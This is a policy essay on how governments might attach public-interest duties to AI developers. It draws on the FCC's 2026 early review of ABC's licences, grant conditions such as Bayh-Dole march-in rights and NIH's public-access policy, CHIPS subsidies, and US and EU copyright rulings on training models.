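Regulators can threaten broadcasters with a standard that is too vague to enforce. On April 28, 2026, the FCC (2026) ordered ABC to seek early renewal of the licences of the eight television stations it owns. The licences had two to five years left, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* (2026). The order cited an investigation into possible unlawful discrimination by Disney, ABC's owner, as the reason. It came a day after President Trump told ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, according to Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses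 After Kimmel Flap* (2026).

The FCC had rarely used its power to order early licence renewals. Szóka and Cohn, who work for TechFreedom, a group that opposes the review, found one earlier use, in 1972, when the FCC called in a renewal only seven months before the licence expired. The day before it issued the ABC order, the FCC had also ordered another company, Bridge News, to renew early.

A month later, on May 28, the FCC sent all broadcasters the notice about their public-interest obligations. In it, the FCC encouraged them to review their practices and listed early renewal among the actions it could take against a station that fell short. The next day, the FCC (2026) invited objections to ABC's applications and said it would also consider whether the stations had served the public interest. That opened the review to complaints about programmes. One objector, the Media Research Center,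 filed 24 pages about ABC's speech that did not mention employment.

Groups that often disagree opposed the review:

- The National Association of Broadcasters called it "unprecedented" and said that it created uncertainty for every station, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026).
- Free Press, a group that campaigns for media reform, argued that the order would remain a threat even if the FCC never acted on it.
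- TechFreedom quoted the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, against himself. In 2019 Carr had denied that the public-interest standard gave the agency a "roving mandate to police speech".

Disney and ABC sued in August. Carr replied that they had chosen the wrong time and the wrong court, because the FCC had not yet decided anything about the renewals (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*).

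On November 25, federal judge Loren AliKhan ordered the review halted while the lawsuit continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove that it had faced unlawful retaliation for its speech. She counted 11 times in the past two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). "This is not a close case," she wrote, as quoted in Kunzelman and Bedayn's *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. But she refused ABC's request for a wider ban on formal or informal threats, because ABC had not specified what those might be. The FCC called the decision to halt the review wrong and said it expected to win in the end.

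AliKhan also rejected Carr's argument about timing. She reasoned that a review in which a company could lose its licences is enough to frighten a broadcaster "of ordinary firmness" before anyone decides anything. ABC's lawyers said the pressure had already led the talk show *The View* to stop inviting political candidates in the months before the 2026 elections, and had sent an interview that Kimmel recorded with a Senate candidate to YouTube instead of television. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but they match what critics of the fairness doctrine had feared.

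For decades the FCC was unwilling to use the public-interest standard against stations that broadcast almost no local news, but in 2026 it used the standard to pressure a network whose programmes the president disliked. A duty on AI developers to "serve the public" would carry a similar risk if a regulator were free to decide what that meant. The C Block rule leaves less room for such misuse, because a hostile official could investigate Verizon without good reason but would still have to find an app or device that the company had blocked.

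### The case against the standard, and the reply

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase attacked the idea that scarcity justified the public-interest standard. Land, steel and paper are scarce too, he argued, but no commission decides which farmer would serve the public best. Governments define who owns a field, and prices determine who gets it. Without ownership, two farmers might sow the same field and ruin both crops, much as two stations on the same frequency ruin each other's broadcasts. On this view, the chaos of the 1920s was a reason to create property rights in frequencies rather than have officials judge programmes. The queue for licences was also long partly because they were free.

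Thomas Hazlett, an economist who later worked at the FCC, argued that Congress replaced an emerging system of property rights in frequencies because established broadcasters wanted protection from competitors and politicians wanted influence over what went on air. Until 1926, the government had in practice protected stations that were already using a frequency, and that year an Illinois court began to recognise such a claim as a kind of property. If Hazlett is right, broadcasters accepted a modest public-interest duty in exchange for a sheltered market. His account also closely fits the events of 2026.

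Defenders of the standard reply that Congress chose to give the frequencies away and, as the donor, may set conditions. They also argue that a market would serve the audiences that attract the most advertising, so programmes for small communities and children would suffer. The FCC adds that there are still far fewer television channels than people who want them.

Coase is right that scarcity does not set frequencies apart from land, and the FCC's point about television channels does not change this. The argument that broadcasters owe something in return for free licences is better, but it is stronger against the original licensees than against companies that bought their stations at full price. The argument about neglected programmes gives a good reason for the public to pay for them, but it does not show that unwilling broadcasters should make them.

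Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the FCC who had backed programming guidelines, came to regard public trusteeship as "very largely a failed regulatory scheme". He proposed charging broadcasters for their frequencies and giving the money to public broadcasting, as Fowler had in 1982. Michael Copps, an FCC commissioner, compared this to paying one's way out of military service. Broadcasters also opposed the fee, which suggests that they thought it would cost them more than the duties did.

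None of this shows that conditions on spectrum are always a mistake. A government can still attach a rule to the frequencies it sells and accept a lower price, as the FCC did with the C Block.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The public trustee model depends on features that an AI model trained on public data mostly lacks:

| Feature | Broadcast licence | C Block licence | AI model trained on public data |
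|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Two nearby stations cannot share a frequency | The same | Any number of developers can copy a web page |
| Exclusion by the state | The state forbids others to transmit | The same | The state does not reserve web pages for one developer |
| Price | Free to the first licensee | $4.7 billion for most of it | Usually free for crawled pages |
| A licence that can be lost | Yes, though the FCC almost never refuses renewal | Yes | No general licence to train |
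| Speech rights | Weaker than those of newspapers | The rule concerns access, not the licensee's views | *Red Lion* does not apply |

Text is not a rival resource, but AI depends on some that are, such as advanced chips and electricity. Developers buy these from other companies.

**Exclusion by the state.** The government stops other people from broadcasting so that a licensee can be heard, but it does not give OpenAI a similar advantage by stopping others from reading or crawling the web. This difference would weaken the analogy most even if text were scarce. Copyright instead lets authors keep developers out. A law that allows training without permission does benefit developers, but it gives all of them the same benefit. The law also protects a developer's secrets and servers, but it does this for every company, and few people think that this protection makes every company a public trustee.

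A broadcaster can lose its licence, but a developer does not need a general licence to train a model in the United States. A regulator therefore has no licence to withhold when a developer neglects a duty, and a statute would have to rely on fines, court orders or some other penalty. The FCC rarely refused to renew a licence, so this difference matters less for ordinary enforcement. It also means that developers do not face the threat that ABC faced, because they have no licence to lose.

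The Supreme Court's decision in *Red Lion* rests on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and the Court has not extended it to the internet. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that the government may not interfere with a private party's editorial choices in order to create what officials consider a better balance of views. It is less clear how far a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech, but a law requiring "fair" or "balanced" answers could not rely on the special treatment of broadcasting. Duties about who may use a model would probably be easier to defend in court, although even disclosure laws face constitutional challenges.

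The wording of the C Block rule is easier to reuse for AI models than its legal basis. An access duty could specify which users a developer may not turn away and which charges it may not impose, whether or not the developer holds a licence.

AI training would more closely resemble spectrum licensing if a government allowed only a few licensed companies to train the most capable models. The state would then be protecting those companies from competitors, and the public could reasonably ask for something in return. But the duty would come from that protection, so it would apply equally to a licensee that had paid for all its training data. The government could also threaten to revoke a licence, which is a good reason to write specific duties before introducing licensing.

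## Public grants and subsidies: duties in exchange for public money

A government can pay AI developers to accept a duty even if it has no licence to withhold from them. Governments already attach conditions to research grants, factory subsidies and time on public supercomputers, and some of these conditions have been in place long enough to have a track record.

### How a grant condition binds

A grant condition binds the recipient because the recipient agrees to it before taking the money. A company that dislikes the terms can turn the grant down, so grant conditions are easier to defend than rules imposed on everyone, although courts limit conditions that burden constitutional rights. Conditions are also simple to enforce, because funders usually pay in instalments and can stop paying if the recipient breaks the terms.

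For US federal grants, eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* gives the penalties in the regulations. An agency can start with special conditions, such as extra reports. If those cannot fix the problem, it can:

- withhold payments until the recipient corrects the failure;
- refuse to cover the costs of the activity concerned;
- suspend or end all or part of the grant;
- refuse further money for the project;
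- start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards.

The value of a grant limits the duties a funder can attach to it. Suppose a government offers a company computing time worth $10 million if it opens its model to outside researchers. The company will probably accept if opening the model costs it $4 million, but if it expects to lose $15 million in sales, it will refuse and the public will get nothing. A university that has hired staff and built laboratories around its grants is much less free to refuse, so a funder can demand more of it.

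That power is now in dispute. On May 29, 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for federal grants. According to the American Hospital Association, cited in *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants* (Singh, 2026), the rules would let agencies change or end existing awards because policy priorities had shifted, and recipients would lose their current routes of appeal. *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines* (Sweet, 2026) reports that the proposal drew nearly 500,000 comments, most of them opposed. Congress then delayed it in a stopgap funding bill that runs to December 11 (National Association of Counties, *Congress passes short-term funding bill*, 2026). A company with other sources of money has good reason to avoid a funder that can rewrite the terms once work has begun.

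### Bayh-Dole and a right that no agency has used

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the agency that paid keeps some rights, including the march-in right. This is the power to make the patent's owner or exclusive licensee license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, lists four grounds for marching in:

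1. The owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use, and is not expected to do so within a reasonable time.
2. There is a health or safety need that the owner or licensee is not reasonably meeting.
3. Federal regulations require some public use of the invention, and the owner or licensee is not reasonably providing it.
4. An exclusive licensee has broken the required agreement to manufacture in the United States, or nobody obtained or waived that agreement.

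Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to use their march-in rights and have refused them all. GAO found that, as of February 2026, no agency had ever used these rights.

Most petitions were about the price of drugs or other medical products. The prostate cancer drug Xtandi could cost an uninsured patient up to $178,000 a year, and three of its patents came from federally funded research at the University of California. The petitioners relied on the Act's definition of practical application, under which the public must be able to get an invention's benefits "on reasonable terms". In March 2023 the health department refused to use its march-in powers. It said the drug was widely available and march-in proceedings would take too long to be an effective way of lowering the price before the patents ran out.

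Part of that delay comes from the statute. Under a provision quoted in KEI's *Bayh-Dole Timeline*, an agency's decision on the first or third ground has no effect until the owner has exhausted its appeals, and the patent's term keeps running in the meantime. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had refused earlier petitions because it holds that price alone is not enough if patients can get the product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*.

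The Act does not specify whether "reasonable terms" include a reasonable price. In January 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Act's regulations, proposed that agencies should never march in over price alone. In December 2023 it proposed guidance that would let agencies consider price, but the draft did not define an unreasonable price. About 91% of the 51,762 comments that GAO analysed supported the guidance, but all 52 from universities opposed it. The universities argued that companies would be less willing to license their inventions if an agency might later intervene over the price. Some of the agencies that helped draft the guidance also disagreed with it, and as of December 2025 NIST had no timetable for finishing it.

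The guidance would probably have affected few drugs. GAO describes a study of the 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022. Only 68 had any patent that disclosed federal funding, and only 18 had such a disclosure in every patent. March-in applies only to federally funded patents, so a competitor could still infringe a drug's other patents.

March-in may be valuable as leverage even though nobody has used it, as several people told GAO. The same report describes a condition that universities do enforce. When a university licenses an invention to a company, the contract usually sets deadlines for developing and selling it. One official said that companies rarely need reminders, and that the university ends the licence if a company fails and may offer the invention to another. The university can look up the deadline, and it has a reason to enforce it because it earns nothing from an idle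 patent. March-in requires an agency to use an untested procedure against its own grantee or that grantee's licensee, and the patients who would benefit can only ask the agency to act.

### The move against Harvard's patents

On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard that the department had begun a march-in process. His letter threatened to take ownership of Harvard's patents or license them to others, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, a law firm's newsletter, lists Harvard's alleged failures to report inventions and claim title on time, to give the required preference to US industry, and to take effective steps to put inventions to practical use. March-in only adds licensees, while taking ownership is a separate remedy meant for late reporting.

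In September, Lutnick said that the government should receive half the profits from university patents that came from federally funded research. Zhang and McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, point out that this would seem to violate the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities own those patents. The administration was also trying to freeze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*, a court ruled for Harvard, and the appeals judges seemed to doubt that the lower court had erred.

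GAO still counted zero march-ins six months after the letter. But the episode resembles the review of ABC's broadcast licences. For decades, agencies refused to march in for petitioners who named a specific drug and its price, and then a department invoked the power against a university already in conflict with the government. The four grounds are more specific than "the public interest", but an official can still interpret "effective steps" broadly.

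### What happened when NIH withheld money

NIH's public-access policy is a better model for a drafter because NIH tried it first as a request, then as a requirement, and finally as a requirement with a penalty. Under the policy, researchers deposit each paper from NIH-funded work in PubMed Central, a free online archive.

| Period | Policy | Share of papers deposited |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Voluntary | 19% |
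| April to August 2008 | Compulsory | 56% (monthly estimate) |
| 2012 | Compulsory, before NIH delayed funding | 75% |
| April 2014 | Compulsory, with delayed funding | 82% |

The first two figures are NIH's own, from a Federal Register notice (2009), and the last two come from Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014). Most of the gain in compliance came from making the policy compulsory. Poynder (2012), a journalist who covered open access, noted that compliance was later levelling off and that NIH kept no statistics on enforcement.

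From July 2013, NIH delayed the next instalment of a grant if required papers were missing. Compliance rose by seven percentage points in under a year. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, withheld 63 payments in a year, and its compliance rate rose from 55% in March 2012 to 69% in April 2014. Some of each increase might have happened anyway, though this is less likely for NIH because its compliance had plateaued before the change.

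Deposits rose faster than the compliance rate. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research* reports that average monthly deposits at NIH rose 54%, from 5,158 papers in 2012 to 7,931 in 2013. Some authors were probably clearing a backlog to get their money released, since the figure fell to 7,057 in 2014. The penalty was mild but common. Problems with public-access reporting at one point delayed about 20% of these continuation awards, according to the University of Maryland's *NIH Public Access Compliance*.

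By 2016, anyone could read 90% of the research that NIH and Wellcome funded, compared with 55% for the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research* cites the conclusion that funders with low rates enforced less and gave researchers less help with depositing papers. The comparison cannot show how much each of these contributed to the low rates.

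NIH was slower to enforce another condition, that researchers publish the results of clinical trials. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, checked trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020 and found that NIH kept funding new research by people who had not reported their earlier results. Of 530 trials due in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, results were eventually reported for 96%, but on time for only 37%, according to CenterWatch's *NIH Considers Increased Enforcement as Two-Thirds of Trials Miss Reporting Deadlines*. The campaign group TranspariMED explains that since October 2021, software has blocked a grantee's annual progress report unless it includes proof that the trial is registered and reported as required, so no official has to decide whether to confront a prominent institution.

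Data sharing has the weakest compliance record. Since 2023 NIH has required every project it funds to have a plan for managing and sharing data. Before that, up to 93% of researchers failed to do what their own data-sharing statements promised, according to *Supporting researcher compliance*. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research* cites a review of medical studies from 2016 to 2021, in which about 8% declared their data public but only 2% made it available. These figures cover many funders and predate the NIH policy, so they are not evidence that it has failed, but they do show why it will be hard to enforce. A computer can check whether a paper is in an archive, but someone has to open a dataset to find out whether it is complete and usable. Likewise, a computer could check whether a developer had met a duty to publish model weights, but a person would have to judge whether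 it had met a duty to publish "useful documentation."

### CHIPS Act subsidies and Intel's shares

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise semiconductor factories in the United States. The Act limited how far recipients could expand chipmaking in China for ten years, required them to repay the subsidy if they broke those limits, and barred them from spending it on share buybacks. The Commerce Department's funding notice of February 2023 also required companies that received more than $150 million to plan affordable childcare for their factory and construction workers, and to share with the government part of any cash flow that exceeded their own forecasts by an agreed margin. The shared amount was capped at 75% of the subsidy.

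The forecast was an awkward basis for a duty, because a pessimistic one helps a company argue that it needs a large subsidy and an optimistic one protects it from having to share its profits. A regulator would have to know the business well to tell which way a company had skewed its forecast.

Intel's award shows how easily such terms can disappear. In November 2024 the department awarded the company up to $7.86 billion, and had paid $2.2 billion by August 2025. On August 7, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign. Two weeks later, Intel announced that the government would take 9.9% of the company in exchange for $5.7 billion in CHIPS money not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a separate defence programme. Intel said the repayment and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion would end. Its amended agreement also dropped the project milestones but kept limits on buybacks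 and on expansion in certain countries.

Shares can replace a profit-sharing clause, since their value rises if the company does well. They are a poor substitute for the milestones, because the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Only two parties had signed the agreement, and both were free to give up terms meant to protect taxpayers, which is a problem for anyone drafting such conditions.

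### What AI developers receive, and on what terms

Public support for AI takes several forms, and little of it comes with a duty that concerns the model:

| Support | Main beneficiaries | Scale | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | University and non-profit researchers | Over 400 research teams by 2025 | Use for an approved research or teaching project |
| Genesis Mission (US) | National laboratories and partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Agreements with 24 organisations announced in December 2025 | Negotiated rules on security, ownership and licensing |
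| AI Factories (EU) | Researchers, start-ups and small companies | 19 sites in 16 countries selected by October 2025 | Free computing time for eligible projects, followed by a report |
| Defense Department contracts (US) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Up to $200 million each, awarded in 2025 | The work that each contract specifies |
| Sales-tax exemption for data centres (Virginia) | Data-centre operators and their tenants | About $930 million in fiscal year 2023 | Usually $150 million of investment and 50 well-paid jobs |

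The National AI Research Resource lends computing power, data and models to researchers who could not otherwise afford them. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but the National Science Foundation has so far run it as a much smaller pilot. Donors of computing time and model access include Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A condition on using the resource would therefore bind university laboratories but not the frontier developers that contribute to it.

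The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a more promising place to attach conditions. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform for training scientific models. Developers want some of these resources, including data they cannot crawl. Under the president's order, the department must set policies on who owns and may license the results, as well as security rules for outside partners. The order does not require partners to open their commercial models, but the department could ask for that in exchange for data that only the government holds.

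Europe has gone further with small companies. In 2024, four companies won the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge and shared €1 million and 8 million hours of chip time on public supercomputers. The winners had to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, released an open model with 30 billion parameters in September 2025. The US National Science Foundation made a similar deal in August 2025, giving $75 million towards a project in which Ai2, the developer of Olmo 3, will build fully open models for science. We can't infer from either example what a frontier developer would accept, because Tilde needed the computing time and Ai2 already published its models.

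Frontier developers have more to gain from land, tax relief and contracts. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres, with a requirement to assess the national-security implications of models developed there. This came close to a safety duty in exchange for a subsidy, but President Trump revoked the order in July, before anyone could see how it worked. His administration has since chosen four federal sites for data centres.

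State tax relief is harder to attach conditions to. At least 36 states exempt data centres from some taxes, so a state that asked for a safety audit could lose the data centre to a neighbouring state that asked only for jobs. The company that gets the relief may also not be the one that trains the model, so a condition would have to cover the data centre's tenants. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle supplies the computing, and OpenAI uses it.

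Procurement affects the model most directly. An order that Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal contracts for language models to include principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If a vendor violates these principles and does not fix the problem, the government can make it pay for removing its system. Guidance from April 2025 also directs agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. These terms protect the government as a customer, and they are still changing. *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (Maxwell, 2026) describes regulators scrambling to adapt to shifting requirements on data ownership. A government could use the same contracts to obtain access for outside researchers, but a vendor that sells mostly to private customers could decline to bid.

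### From funded research to a trained model

Some people argue that the state may set terms for a model without offering a new subsidy, because taxpayers already paid for much of the science in the training data. Their premise is plausible, since academic PDFs were the second-largest source in Olmo 3's main training stage and public money must have paid for many of them.

A university that takes an NIH grant accepts its conditions. UC Santa Cruz University Library's *NIH Revised Public Access Policy Moved Up to July 1, 2025* explains that by taking the money, authors also give NIH a nonexclusive right to use their manuscript for federal purposes, including putting it online. A developer that then crawls the paper has signed nothing and received nothing from NIH. The nonexclusive right lets NIH publish the paper but does not let it stop anyone else from using it. NIH does not authorise broad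 reuse by the public either, according to Emory University's *NIH Public Access Policy*, so the developer needs a copyright exception or the copyright holder's permission, neither of which involves an agreement with NIH.

Patents work differently, because the march-in right follows the patent to later owners and exclusive licensees. But the right covers only inventions made under the grant. A model that a company trained with its own money is not covered merely because its training data included a grant-funded paper, just as a drug is not covered merely because its inventor read one.

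Tracing public funding through to a model would also be a serious problem. GAO found that some patents fail to disclose their federal funding or disclose it wrongly, even though the law requires disclosure and a patent has named inventors. A model learns from millions of documents, funded by dozens of governments and charities. If each funder could set terms for the model, the terms would soon conflict.

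A funder could require grantees to publish under a licence that imposes duties on AI developers. The licence would cover only future work, and a developer that could rely on a copyright exception would not need it. The requirement could also undermine the policy of free access to publicly funded research. Taxpayers paid for the research so that people could use it, and free access is already their return. A hospital building a diagnostic tool from the same papers would also have to check the licence terms.

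The argument for public-interest duties is much stronger when the state gives the developer something directly, such as a supercomputer, a closed dataset or money to train the model. The developer can then see what duties it would take on before it agrees, and nobody has to measure how much of the model came from public science.

### Writing a condition that would work

Suppose a government offers a developer 10 million hours of chip time to train a model. If the government asked the developer to "share the benefits with the public", it would have the same trouble that agencies had with "reasonable terms". A better condition would require the developer to place the model's weights in a named archive, under a named licence, within 30 days of offering the model to customers.

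The contract should also specify who can start enforcement. The archive's software could check for the weights and block the next batch of hours if they were missing, much as NIH's software blocks progress reports. A researcher who found the files incomplete could complain to a named adjudicator, who would have to decide within 60 days. Before changing the terms, the government and the developer would have to publish the change and let researchers object, which might have slowed a deal like Intel's.

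The penalty has to be small enough that the funder is willing to impose it. A funder that can only cancel the whole project will hesitate, because cancellation wastes the work it has already paid for and punishes staff who did nothing wrong. Losing 10% of the remaining hours for each month of delay would hurt the developer without destroying the model.

Once the developer has used its last hour of computing time, however, the government has nothing left to withhold. The government could take a licence to the weights at the start, as NIH does with manuscripts, so that it would not have to win a dispute over march-in rights later. It would still need a copy of the weights, so it should release the final batch of hours only after the developer has deposited a copy with an independent custodian.

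## Choosing the legal basis for a duty on AI developers

To bind a developer that takes no public money, a drafter needs another legal basis, meaning a power or right that can support the duty. The main options differ in whom they cover, what they can require and how easily a developer can avoid them.

| Legal basis | Whom it reaches | What it can demand | How a developer could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
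| Copyright exception | Developers that would infringe copyright without it | Terms connected with the copying, such as disclosure, opt-outs or payment | Buy licences, use free material, or train in a country with looser rules |
| Licence terms set by contributors | Developers that need the contributors' permission | Credit, or release on the same terms | Rely on an exception, or leave the material out |
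| Public body that controls data | Developers that want data they cannot get elsewhere | Almost anything a contract can contain | Do without the data |
| Market access | Anyone who sells in the jurisdiction, wherever they train | Duties about the product and how the developer made it | Withdraw the product or launch it elsewhere |
| Procurement | Companies that sell to the government | Duties about what the government buys | Decline to bid |
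| Developer licence | Anyone who needs the licence to train or release a model | Broad duties, with loss of the licence as the penalty | Move abroad, or stay below the size that requires a licence |
| General statute | Whoever the statute names | Anything the constitution allows | Stay below the threshold, or challenge the law in court |

Copyright exceptions, contributors' licences and public data bodies rely on control over data, so they fit the argument from the commons best. But they fail if a developer can lawfully get the same data without accepting the terms. A government can also impose duties through market access, procurement, developer licences or general statutes, which don't depend on who made the training data.

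### What US courts have decided about training

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new purpose is "transformative", which counts in the copier's favour.

Two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on generative AI in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assessed three uses of books separately, as Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) explains. He held that training and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

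Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies. Anthropic asked permission to appeal before the trial, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup's Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal* (2025). It then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. LexisNexis describes this as the largest known copyright payout in US history, and Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved it in July 2026. The authors had already lost their claim over training, and won this money because of how Anthropic had obtained the books.

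In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use of 13 authors' books highly transformative. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. Meta won, but Chhabria thought developers would lose most such cases if plaintiffs presented better evidence. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarises the ruling as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to the other side's poor lawyering.

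Chhabria had in mind evidence of market dilution, in which AI-written books compete with human ones without copying any of them. Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* explains that Alsup did not accept this as a harm under copyright law. He compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write. Chhabria replied that no schoolchild can produce countless competing books. Their disagreement matters for the commons because dilution is the legal version of the complaint that chatbots replace their sources. But even if Chhabria is right, the claim belongs to copyright owners, not the public.

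No appeals court has reviewed either ruling. In June 2026 the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked to appeal early, but only about Meta's downloads from pirate libraries (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026)). In July Chhabria told them to wait until the issue could be appealed together with other cases (Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026)). He has set the first trial over Meta's alleged book piracy, in a related case, for May 3, 2027 (PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026)).

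The first appellate ruling on AI training went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, a rival service. Headnotes are Westlaw editors' short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), decided on September 29, the Third Circuit held that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use because ROSS used them for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and aimed to compete with it directly.

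ROSS had argued that its customers never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court looked beyond the training step to the product, which helped people find relevant law just as Westlaw did. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but headnotes were quicker, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying". A chatbot trained on a novel has a less obvious competitor. ROSS's system also generated no text, and the court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case, so the ruling does not settle whether OpenAI or Google may train models on web data.

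Two pending cases may come closer. In early November 2026, a New York judge had not yet ruled on claims that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government supports the developers, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. In California, Judge Eumi Lee heard the music publishers' case against Anthropic on October 21 but did not rule (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She has called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

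Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026) describes a growing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. The firm defends developers in one of these lawsuits, but the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* do agree on that point. They differ on how much weight to give market harm.

### What an exception is worth to a developer

A legislature could offer to permit training on the open web in exchange for audits. That permission is worth a great deal to developers if such training is currently unlawful, but nothing if it is already lawful. While the courts are undecided, its value is somewhere in between.

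If a court ruled against OpenAI on all 10.8 million works and awarded $750 for each, the usual minimum when an owner chooses fixed damages, the total would be $8.1 billion. The real figure could be much lower, because not every work would qualify and a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work. But if the developer saw a one-in-four chance of losing $8 billion, a statute that removed the risk would be worth about $2 billion to it, and it might accept duties that cost less than that. After a final ruling that training is fair use, the developer would have no reason to accept any duties.

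A drafter who wants to attach conditions to a copyright exception should therefore act before the appeals courts rule on fair use. Congress could still narrow fair use afterwards and offer developers a conditional exception, but they would have a serious constitutional argument against this because the Supreme Court regards fair use as one of copyright's protections for free speech. US states cannot offer such an exception because copyright is federal law.

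A copyright exception also raises a problem of fairness, because it takes a right away from authors. If developers give the public access to their models in return, the public is compensated for a right that authors lost. A legislature could divide the compensation between authors and the public, but authors have the first claim to it because the rights were theirs.

*Bartz* suggests a narrower bargain that works even if training is lawful. Anthropic paid because of where it got its copies, so a developer may value a source of lawful ones. A national library that has scanned public-domain books could provide the scans under a contract that sets terms for the resulting model.

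### The European Union's exceptions for text and data mining

The EU already has copyright exceptions that come with conditions. A 2019 directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, in two situations. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions, such as universities and museums, when they mine for scientific research. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies. Both articles require lawful access to the material.

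Copyright owners can opt out of Article 4, but not Article 3, by expressly reserving their rights. For material online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. A commercial developer may therefore train on a German blog unless the blogger has reserved the right, while a university may mine the blog for research even if the blogger has done so.

A Hamburg court held that the mining exceptions covered an image dataset made by the non-profit LAION, but the case was still on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). A Munich court found that song lyrics were "reproducibly included" in OpenAI's models and that the exceptions did not cover those copies. A European developer can thus train a model lawfully and still infringe copyright with the resulting model.

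The Article 4 terms protect individual owners. A legislature could add terms to protect the public, for example by limiting the commercial exception to developers that publish a training-data summary. Developers could respond by licensing what they need or by training abroad, since copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. To address training abroad, the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and its preamble extends this to models trained elsewhere. It is still debatable whether this works against a developer that trained its model lawfully abroad.

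### Why share-alike licences may not bind a model

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone adapt an article if they release the result on the same terms. It seems to follow that a model trained on Wikipedia must be released too. For that to be true of a closed model, however, the developer's position has to meet four conditions:

1. Training involved copying that copyright law controls.
2. No exception or fair-use rule allowed that copying.
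3. The model counts as "adapted material", meaning something based on the article in a way that needs the author's permission.
4. The developer shares the model with the public.

Copying is usually easy to show, since developers copy pages before they train on them. Most claims would fail because the claimant must also show that the copying needed permission, and a Creative Commons licence, by its own terms, does not apply where it didn't. Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) conclude in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* that if the EU's text and data mining exceptions prevail over licence terms, developers can train on material under these licences without accepting any share-alike duty.

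They also see significant problems with the concept of adapted material. A translation of an article is clearly an adaptation, but a set of weights that reflects billions of pages is hard to describe as an altered version of any one of them. Even if the weights were an adaptation, a company that keeps them on its own servers and sells answers has arguably not shared the model, so the duty might never arise.

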